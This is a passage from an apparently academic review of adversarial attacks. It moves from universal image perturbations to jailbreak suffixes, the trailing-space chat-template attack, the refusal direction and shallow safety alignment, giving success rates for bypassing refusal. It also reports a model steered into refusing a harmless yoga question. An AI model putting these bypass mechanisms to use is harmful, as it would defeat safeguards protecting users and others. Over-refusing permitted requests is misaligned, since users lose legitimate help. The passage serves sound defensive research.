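An ordinary perturbation looks like noise when its contrast is increased. The universal perturbations contain shapes that resemble their target classes, including dog and cat heads, car outlines, and mushrooms. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from each perturbation and measured how often each patch alone succeeded as an attack. The most successful patches were also the easiest to recognise, so the network was responding to the parts that look meaningful to people.

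The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when moved across the image, whereas ordinary perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This difference follows largely from universality. A photograph moved a little to the left is still a photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it. If the network's output depends little on position, moving the photograph left has the same effect as moving the perturbation right.

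The perturbations that look more meaningful to people therefore teach a new network less. This can happen because a faint bird's head is a real sign of a bird but only one of many, so a network that has learned only that sign will miss most birds. The result also shows that a non-robust feature can be meaningful to people, because a recognisable cue can be so faint that a small change reverses it.

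### Why the transfer results seem to conflict

Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than image-specific ones, both to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16. They concluded that the networks share fewer of the features that universal perturbations use. But the first universal perturbations fooled other networks fairly often, and *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes universal perturbations as transferring better than image-specific ones.

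Much of the conflict comes from how researchers count success. The early experiments counted any change of label, while Park and colleagues counted only changes to the target class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) used both measures on the same perturbations, which were aimed at the class "sea lion" in networks with 1,000 classes.

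| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Any change of label | Changed to "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.7% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |

When transferred to a network of a different design, the perturbations changed the labels of 35% to 60% of images, but the network classified at most 1.6% of images as sea lions, the target class. The perturbations disrupted the second network without giving it much evidence for the target class. A high fooling rate on other networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks share features of that class.

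Image-specific perturbations that target a chosen class also transfer poorly to networks of a different design, so the table alone does not show that universal ones transfer worse. Park and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they measured both kinds in the same way, although they tested transfer to only two networks.

Transfer to a chosen class is not always weak. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes universal perturbations, computed on a CLIP model, that make a range of other models assign many images to the chosen class. This may be because CLIP learns from much broader data than a ten-class network and so has more in common with other models. That explanation would fit the view that universal perturbations use non-robust features, but transfer alone cannot confirm that view.

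### Disruption in the early layers

If a perturbation can disrupt other networks without carrying the target class, it may not need features of any class. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, proposed an account of this kind. Write f(x) for the activations in one layer when the network processes image x. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x)δ

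where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each activation changes when each pixel changes. Some directions in the space of images produce a much larger change than others. A singular vector of the Jacobian is, roughly, the direction that the layer amplifies most. If many images have similar Jacobians, one vector can disturb the layer for all of them, and later layers pass the disturbance on to the final answer.

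This calculation uses no labels, yet a vector computed from just 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images. The same vector fooled ResNet-50 on 47%, slightly more than the 44% for the vector computed on ResNet-50 itself. Many of the patterns looked like edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that this explains why they transfer between networks. Networks of all designs learn to detect edges in their early layers, so false edges should confuse all of them.

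A later test supports part of this account. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) applied the original method to nine networks, including two vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches before processing it. The fooling rate ranged from 13% to 50%, and attacks on earlier layers again worked better than attacks on later ones. The original study had found that settings producing clearer edges also fooled VGG-19 more often, but for most of the newer networks the relationship was nearly the opposite. False edges may therefore be a good explanation for VGG-19 but a poor one for image networks in general.

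Kuvshinova and colleagues also found a pattern that clearly comes from the network's design. On one vision transformer, the perturbation formed a grid along the borders between the patches into which the network divides the image. Photographs have no such borders, so the grid is unlikely to predict any label. The attack variant that produced it changes only 5% of the pixels but can change them a lot, so the result may not apply to faint perturbations spread over the whole image.

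### Curved boundaries

The geometric account starts from a different question: how can a single vector move so many images across a decision boundary? Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) attributed this to a shared subspace that contains most of the shortest paths across the boundary, and their explanation treats each stretch of boundary as flat. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) showed that this flat model is insufficient. If the shared subspace has m dimensions, the model guarantees a universal perturbation whose length grows with √m, and for deep networks m is too large for this guarantee to explain why such short perturbations work.

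A perturbation that does not point towards the nearest boundary can still cross it if the boundary curves around the image. Similarly, a person standing one metre from the wall of a circular room with a radius of 50 metres can walk at right angles to the shortest route to the wall and still reach it after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 metres. If the wall were flat, they would never reach it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this for many images at once. Take each image's distance from the boundary as the unit of length, and suppose that near most images the boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions in one shared subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a universal perturbation with a length of roughly

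1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

The more sharply the boundary curves, the shorter the perturbation can be. One test of this used 100 images to estimate the directions in which the boundary curves most for LeNet, a small early network, trained on CIFAR-10. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. Random vectors from the subspace used in the flat model did much worse.

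The theory could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because several of these curved directions were nearly the same in LeNet and a second network. But the theorem does not require these directions to predict the label, so it neither supports nor contradicts the view that universal perturbations use non-robust features.

### Directions that also carry accuracy

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) tested whether those curved directions help networks classify ordinary images. For each class, it identified the directions along which the boundary between that class and all the others curves most. Moving an image far enough along one of these directions pushed it towards the class almost regardless of what the image showed, so each direction is a universal perturbation for its class. In one example, adding a faint diamond pattern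 to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

They then kept only the parts of the images that lay along a chosen set of directions. With a fairly small number of the most curved directions, the networks often kept most of their accuracy, including on images not used in training. The flattest directions contributed little to accuracy. Standard attacks, including the universal perturbations of 2016, lay largely along the directions that mattered for accuracy.

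If the network classifies images using the same directions that perturbations exploit, removing those directions should reduce both its accuracy and its vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from ImageNet photographs by shrinking and re-enlarging them before giving them to the network AlexNet. At the strongest setting, existing image-specific perturbations fooled the network on 42% of images instead of 100%, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. The same perturbations scaled up to ten times their size still fooled it on 88%.

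The experiment by Jetley and colleagues is the best geometric evidence that universal perturbations use features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. It is compatible with the weak signal that Park and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Jetley and colleagues kept many directions at once, several for each class, and measured how much they helped a network that had already learned to use them. Park and colleagues measured how much a new network could learn from the few patterns in universal perturbations, and a direction can be of little use by itself even when it belongs to a very useful set.

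### Perturbations that drown out the image

Zhang and colleagues compared the influence of the image and the perturbation on a classifier's output. A classifier computes a score for each class before it picks a label. They recorded these scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, then calculated whether the image's scores or the perturbation's scores correlated more strongly with the combined input's scores. To check this method, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases, the network gave the combined picture the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph's scores had the stronger correlation in 96% of those cases.

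When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the scores for the combination followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image alone. The image behaved like noise added to a photograph. The result was reversed for an image-specific perturbation, whose own scores had little relation to the combined ones. This suggests that an image-specific perturbation acts by combining with details of the particular image. Universal perturbations without a chosen target also dominated the combined scores less.

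If the image is only background noise, the attacker's choice of images for computing the perturbation should matter little. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs from other collections worked about as well as those from ImageNet. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion after comparing methods under the same conditions. However, plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of images does matter somewhat.

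Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same dominance inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few units are much more active than the rest. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. The pattern held across seven networks. Fine-tuning the networks to classify other low-entropy images correctly cut the average attack success rate from 79.4% to 2.8%, which makes it more likely that dominance is part of how the attack works. However, Sun and colleagues studied perturbations made with Zhang and colleagues' method, and other methods may produce weaker dominance.

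Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations "are features", meaning that the network responds to the pattern without needing the image. But a non-robust feature must also predict the label in ordinary data, and their correlations do not test whether the perturbations do.

Changing the invented example of the spot and the background shows how much the two can differ. The spot stays the same, but there are now 250,000 background pixels, and the clue in each is much fainter, at 0.0004y. The sum of the background pixels, divided by 500, is then 0.2y plus noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only this sum is right on 58% of images, barely better than guessing. The best classifier gives the background a correspondingly small weight and is right on 97.8%.

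Darkening every pixel by 0.05 moves the background sum by 25, which is 125 times the size of the natural clue. Even with the background's small weight, this shift outweighs the spot, and about 70% of the images in class +1 now get the label −1. The background is a real feature and the classifier does not give it too much weight, but the attack supplies far more of it than any natural image would. A new network that learned only from this perturbation would do poorly on clean images.

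Universal perturbations for image classifiers are probably closer to this case than to pure bugs. The curvature, Jacobian and dominance accounts are compatible with this view, since all three describe how a network responds to a pattern without specifying how well the pattern predicts the label. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists non-robust features, shared boundary directions and large Jacobians as separate explanations. On present evidence, non-robust features partly explain universal perturbations, but much less than they explain ordinary ones.

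## Do jailbreak suffixes carry features of the training data?

Universal image perturbations work partly because they contain patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs. If jailbreak suffixes work the same way, they contain patterns that go with compliant answers in ordinary text. Researchers have traced some attacks on language models to patterns in the training data, but those attacks are simpler than jailbreak suffixes. The evidence for suffixes is indirect, and nobody seems to have run the learnability test on them.

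### What a feature means in text

The definition of Ilyas and colleagues needs two things that text does not readily supply: a set of permitted changes and a label.

Text has no agreed measure of a small change, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an adversary could make edits like that, even the best features would count as non-robust, because the correct answer would change too. The permitted changes therefore have to be those that don't change the correct answer, which for jailbreaks includes adding any suffix.

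The label can be defined in two ways. In pretraining, it is the next token, so a feature is useful if it helps to predict that token. In safety fine-tuning, we can set y = +1 if the example answer complies and y = −1 if it refuses. A pattern can be useful for one label and irrelevant to the other. For example, it might help to predict that a numbered list comes next without helping to predict whether the answer complies or refuses. It could still lead to a harmful answer, because a model that has started a list is no longer refusing.

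An invented example shows how a readable cue can be a non-robust feature for the second label. Suppose the example answers in the fine-tuning data comply with 9,000 requests and refuse 1,000. A third of the answered requests ask for a list, but only 1% of the refused ones do. The cue is useful, because 3,000 of the 3,010 requests that contain it get a compliant answer. Now suppose an attacker adds the cue to a harmful request, and the rest of the request makes refusal 20 times as likely as compliance. The cue is about 33 times as common among answered requests, so a model that treats it as independent evidence will favour compliance by 33 to 20, a probability of about 62%. The model was right to learn the cue, but adding it left the request as harmful as before.

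### The first universal triggers

Work on universal attacks in text began with simpler tasks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever input they are added to. Their clearest results come from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence cut the accuracy of three models on entailment examples from about 90% to less than 1%.

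To see whether such words came from the data, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word w and each label y:

log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

This is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. The trigger words scored high for the labels they pushed the models towards, and the most effective trigger for entailment examples had the highest score. Wallace and colleagues also took words with the highest scores for "contradiction" straight from the dataset, without searching for an attack, and added them to entailment examples. One model's accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The words predict the label in ordinary data and mislead the model when an attacker adds them, so they meet both parts of the definition.

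Triggers were much less successful at making models choose "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models recognised entailment by the number of words the two sentences share, and no fixed word can increase that number for every pair. A universal attack can use only features that the same change can add to any input. This restriction may help explain why universal image perturbations contain fewer useful patterns than image-specific ones.

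The link to the data was weaker for reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. The trigger for "why" questions included "because", the word most strongly associated with such answers in the dataset. But some trigger words for other questions never appeared near the relevant answers, and strings built only from strongly associated words did little better than inserting the target answer alone. Much of the effect came from a crude rule the models had learned, which was apparently to choose an answer of the type the question word calls for. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time.

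The last target was GPT-2, an early language model that continues text. A nonsensical trigger made its smallest version produce racist text and had a similar effect on a larger version, but Wallace and colleagues found no pattern in the training data that would explain this. Jailbreak suffixes resemble this case more than the others, because they also have to change what a model writes in open-ended text.

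### A stray space

One later attack on chat models does have a traceable source. As Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, a mistake in another experiment revealed that a single space at the end of the chat template makes many models answer harmful requests. The space comes after the marker that opens the model's reply, so it is not a suffix in the sense used here, and an ordinary user of a chat service could not add it.

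A language model's tokeniser divides text into tokens. Because spaces are extremely common, it usually merges each one with the word that follows, so a space rarely forms a token by itself. Lin and colleagues tokenised 10,000 samples of web text and found that, with five of the six tokenisers they tested, these lone spaces were followed by a number at least 96% of the time. A lone space therefore predicts a number, and a reply that begins with a number will often be a list.

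The table shows results for 100 harmful requests. A reply counts as harmful if it contains no standard refusal phrase. This rule agreed with human judgement in 74 of 80 cases.

| Model | Harmful replies, no added space | Harmful replies, added space | Replies starting with a number, added space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 82% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 97% |
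| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | 0% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the space, no model started its replies with a number. With it, Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral switched to numbers, as the list explanation predicts. Llama-7B did not, although the space affected it almost as strongly, so the explanation covers only some of the models.

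Llama-2 uses the same tokeniser as Vicuna but was unaffected. It normally begins its replies with a space, which suggests that its fine-tuning had trained it to continue from one. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, once unchanged and once with a single space before them. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the first model and 23% of requests to the second. The two training sets differed only in the space, so this is good evidence that a model's response to a token depends on where that token appeared in its training data. The second model remained vulnerable to other characters.

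The lone space is thus a useful and brittle feature if the label is the next token. It doesn't predict compliance in the web text where the models learned it, and it weakens refusal only through the kind of reply it triggers.

### Suffixes fitted to harmless answers

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to extend the image result to jailbreak suffixes. They reasoned that if suffixes work through features, a suffix fitted to a harmless feature might also weaken refusal.

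They took 1,000 harmless prompts and answers and had a language model rewrite the answers as either poems or numbered points. They then fitted one suffix to each set, so that the model would answer any prompt in that style. Some suffixes consisted of tokens, and others of embeddings, the vectors a model converts tokens into before processing them. They tested each suffix on 500 harmless prompts, to see whether the style carried over, and on 520 harmful requests, to see whether the model still refused.

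| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: style on harmless prompts | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: style on harmless prompts | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| List, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, embeddings | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| List, embeddings | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The most informative results are from Llama-2, where both token suffixes produced their styles equally well. Both were fitted to data in which every answer complied, but only the list suffix weakened refusal. Fitting a suffix to compliant answers is therefore not enough to weaken refusal, which suggests that something about lists matters.

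The Mistral results are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues give no figure for Mistral without a suffix. Lin and colleagues measured 21%, but this is a rough substitute because they used fewer requests and judged replies differently. Both token suffixes scored well above 21%, so they probably had a real effect. But Mistral refuses so unreliably that almost any odd text after the request might have some effect, so a suffix fitted to harmless answers in no particular style would have been a useful control. The poem suffix also produced less compliant answers, which averaged 2.74 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), compared with 4.32 for the list suffix.

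Zhao and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They fitted suffixes to harmful requests and answers, added them to harmless prompts and looked for recognisable styles in the replies. A token suffix produced bullet points on 78.6% of harmless prompts and got answers to 77.8% of harmful requests. One embedding suffix made the model write its answers like computer programs, and another made it repeat itself. The two embedding suffixes each changed the style of between 54% and 63% of replies to harmless prompts and got answers to about 90% of harmful requests.

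These examples show that jailbreak suffixes can have a recognisable style, but not how often they do. Zhao and colleagues picked out the examples by reading the replies, and they acknowledge that they could not recognise a style in some suffixes. A suffix's style also doesn't necessarily explain its success. A "storytelling" suffix got answers to 93.5% of harmful requests but produced stories on only 28.6% of harmless prompts, so its success probably came mostly from something other than storytelling.

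A meaningless string can also be optimised to produce a trait unrelated to compliance. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found single suffixes that made three small models answer 73% to 97% of new prompts in German. The suffixes transferred to related models to some extent, but the same method was less effective against refusal.

### Why lists and not poems?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that harmful requests often call for step-by-step instructions, so a search for an effective suffix tends to find one that elicits a list. This would explain why suffixes fitted to harmful data produce bullet points. It explains less well why a model trained to refuse such requests would stop refusing when prompted to write a list.

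The invented example suggests one explanation. If fine-tuning data contain many compliant lists but almost no refusals in list form, a list cue is evidence for compliance, while a poem cue may be evidence for neither compliance nor refusal. The stray-space results suggest another explanation. A numbered list has to begin with a number, which leaves no room for the usual opening apology, whereas a poem can begin with almost anything, including a refusal. Both explanations may be right. Where the fine-tuning data are public, researchers could easily check the first by counting how often answers in each style are refusals.

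When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the harmless answers, with no suffix, training on lists again made them answer far more harmful requests than training on poems. The difference between styles therefore does not seem to come from how the suffixes were fitted. GPT-4o answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, but answered 72.7% after training on lists, 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless answers. The ordinary answers served as an unstyled control, which the suffix experiment lacked.

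Zhao and colleagues describe the styles they studied as robust features because people can recognise them, and add that there may be non-robust features that people cannot recognise. Ilyas and colleagues instead define robustness by whether a feature stays predictive under attack. On their definition, a list cue that predicts compliance until an attacker adds it to a harmful request is non-robust, even if people can recognise it. Nobody has measured whether such a cue does predict compliance. Zhao and colleagues show that a suffix can make a model write lists and that the model then answers harmful requests, but they did not check whether anything in the suffix correlates with lists or compliance in the training data. Wallace and colleagues did make this kind of check for their trigger words.

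The embedding suffixes can't fill this gap, even though they gave the most striking numbers. Unlike token suffixes, they aren't limited to the vectors in the model's vocabulary, so most of them don't correspond to any text. Researchers have studied similar vectors, known as soft prompts, to adapt models to ordinary tasks. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector with the nearest token produces gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes earlier findings that the nearest tokens can even contradict the task, and that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. Soft prompts also seem to work differently inside the model. In *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), they left the representations in earlier layers largely unchanged, unlike written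 instructions and examples.

An embedding suffix can therefore trigger a style of reply that the model learned from text, but the suffix itself cannot match a pattern in that text. The figures for token suffixes are better evidence of whether suffixes contain features of the training data. That leaves much less evidence, because the program-like, repetitive and storytelling suffixes were all embeddings.

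### Bugs that induce features

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes the same kind of attack differently. It reports that machine-found jailbreaks are far from the text a model normally receives, even compared with prompts with very similar meanings. Yet they change the model's activations in an orderly way. A method given no labels for which prompts were jailbreaks could separate them from the comparison prompts using the activations alone. The researchers could also use what they learned about this change to make the model more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks, or to make it answer harmful requests without one. They concluded that such jailbreaks are "bugs" that induce "features".

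The experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which unreadable strings produced lists and other familiar kinds of text, fit the feature half of this description. Whether the bug half also fits depends on what being far from normal text implies. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input, so a very unusual input can still have an extreme value of an ordinary feature. In the invented image example with 250,000 background pixels, for instance, the attack supplied 125 times the natural clue, but the feature was real.

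Strangeness alone therefore doesn't show that a suffix is a bug. *Between the Bars* found that the attacks are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce, which gives some reason to suspect a link to compliance in ordinary text. But this doesn't settle the question, because a string could resemble harmful outputs without containing anything that goes with compliance.

### A learnability test for suffixes

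A version of the image test for suffixes could work as follows:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests, and randomly assign each one a target, either refusal or compliance.
2. For each request, find a suffix that makes an existing chat model produce the assigned response.
3. Take a language model that has had no safety fine-tuning and train it on the requests with their suffixes, paired with the assigned responses.
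4. Test the new model on fresh requests without suffixes, half of them harmful, to see whether it refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest.

The new model should do better than chance at deciding which requests to refuse if the suffixes contain features, but not if they contain only quirks of the original chat model. In the invented list example, suppose the compliance suffixes contain the list cue, the refusal suffixes don't, and the new model learns only this cue, complying when it is present and refusing otherwise. It would answer a third of the harmless requests and refuse 99% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

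A language model learns a good deal about harm in pretraining, so it might do better than chance without learning anything from the suffixes. Training a second model with the same suffixes shuffled among the requests would show how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining. Where a request's own content is the main clue, the text equivalent of shifted targets would help. Every harmful request would be paired with a compliant response and every harmless one with a refusal. A model that learned only from the requests would then be wrong almost every time, and only the suffixes could push it towards the right answers. Even with this control, someone would have to check the suffixes for readable clues, since a suffix that leads to refusal might simply contain an obviously dangerous word.

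A negative result would be harder to interpret than it is for images. An image perturbation covers the same pixels as the picture, but a suffix comes after the request, so the new model might learn to use only the end of the message, which would carry no signal once the suffix is removed. Repeating the test with ordinary phrases that are known to predict compliance would show whether the new model can learn from text in that position. The test would also need many different suffixes, because a model could memorise a single universal one, as may have happened to some extent with universal image perturbations.

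No published study seems to have run this test on jailbreak suffixes. In the closest study, *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to turn ordinary sentences into strings that look like gibberish to people but that language models can still translate back. They replaced the instructions in a set of 1,000 instructions and answers with such strings, trained three models on the result, and compared them with models trained on readable instructions, random tokens or no instructions.

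| Model | Readable | Unreadable | Random tokens | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |

The figures are average scores on a broad collection of test questions. Models trained on unreadable instructions did about as well as those trained on readable ones, so the unreadable strings must have contained something the models could learn from. But the two smaller models scored within about three percentage points of these scores when trained with no instructions, so most of their ability came from the answers or from pretraining.

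The strings also keep many words from the original sentences, and performance fell substantially when Duan and colleagues prevented this. The surviving words do not fully explain the results, because GPT-4o answered 53% of simple maths problems in unreadable form but only 25% when the original words were shuffled and mixed with symbols. Still, these strings preserve the meaning of an instruction, whereas a jailbreak suffix overrides a refusal. The learnability test also relies on responses that are wrong for the request, and in this experiment each answer was right for the instruction. The results make it plausible that machine-found strings can carry learnable patterns from one model to another, but they do not show that jailbreak suffixes carry patterns that predict compliance.

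## How does one suffix override refusal on many requests?

Researchers know a good deal about what jailbreak suffixes do inside a model, although it is unclear what the suffixes contain. The open models studied so far rely on much the same narrow mechanism to refuse very different requests, so a suffix that disables it for one request will often disable it for others.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a part of a model's representations that controls whether it refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its representations at the chat-template tokens that follow the user's text, which are the last tokens the model reads before it replies. If x is the representation at one layer and one of these tokens, then

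r = (average of x over harmful requests) − (average of x over harmless requests)

Every combination of layer and token gives a candidate for r. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for a separate set of requests.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how such a direction works. Suppose harmful requests have an average representation of (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference, r = (4, 3), has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). A representation's component along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, which is 6.4 for the average harmful request and 1.4 for the average harmless one. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component is above the midpoint, 3.9.

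Two harmful requests might have representations (6, 3) and (4, 5). Their components along r are 6.6 and 6.2, so the model refuses both. A suffix that shifts both representations by (−4, −1) lowers each component by 3.8, and the model answers both. A shift of (−3, 4) is longer, but it is perpendicular to r and changes neither component, so the model still refuses both.

A single direction can have a large effect even though real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the component along r from all of a model's representations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing r changed scores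 on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because a request is unclear, and found that each had its own direction. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so one direction is a reasonable first approximation for predicting whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computed a close variant of the single direction for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using refused and answered prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones, and confirmed that adding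 or removing it had the expected effects.

### A decision made in the first few words

The refusal direction acts just before the reply begins, and safety fine-tuning also has most of its effect there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

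Refusal depends largely on these openings. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. For pretrained Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who apologises and says they cannot do something rarely goes on to do it, so fine-tuning could make the models look safe just by making the apology likely.

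The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is enough during training:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Fine-tuning can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to fine-tuned and pretrained models and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

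Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In the later, reward-based stage, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never begins a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples where a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

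| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, on requests from Zou and colleagues' collection | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The suffixes became less effective, which supports the idea that they exploit shallow training. But the extra training stopped almost all attacks that supply a harmful opening, while suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, so a suffix probably does more than change the first few words of the response. The extra safety examples may also have strengthened refusal in general, which would explain some of the improvement.

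Shallow safety alignment is an avoidable result of fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard preference-based training.

### How far a suffix pushes

If refusal depends on one direction at the start of the reply, a successful suffix should move requests against that direction. Arditi and colleagues checked this with one suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model with no suffix, with the jailbreak suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. The requests' representations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when there was no suffix or a random one, but with the jailbreak suffix they aligned about as weakly as those of harmless requests.

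That was one suffix on one small model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. They used a language model to classify each attack as a success or failure, and in a check its labels matched human labels 98.65% of the time.

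For each combination of request and suffix, they measured three things:

- the request's starting component along the refusal direction, before adding the suffix
- the push, which is how far the suffix lowers that component
- the sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the representation in directions perpendicular to refusal.

They then used all three factors to predict success. The coefficients below are comparable within each model because each factor has a standard deviation of 1.

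| Model | Push | Starting component | Sideways shift | Variation explained by all three | Variation explained by similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 0.688 | 0.048 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 0.592 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 0.194 | 0.008 |

A coefficient of 3.05 means raising the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, with the other factors at their averages. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting component predicted success better. The variation columns give the marginal R², the share of variation explained by the measured factors alone. It excludes variation from unmeasured differences in how easy requests are to target and how potent suffixes are.

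The last column comes from a separate analysis by Ball and colleagues. They found that a suffix made for one request works only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning, and similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. This is good evidence that suffixes act mostly on something harmful requests have in common, not on their subject matter.

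We would expect the push to matter, because the refusal direction was chosen for its control over refusal. Nearly any attack that stops a model refusing should lower the component along that direction. The result therefore shows that suffixes work by lowering this component, but not what causes it to fall. Ball and colleagues measured only the size of each sideways shift, not its direction. Their results support the idea that universal suffixes share a push against refusal, but they don't show that a suffix moves every request by the same vector, as it does in the two-dimensional example.

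### How a suffix takes over attention

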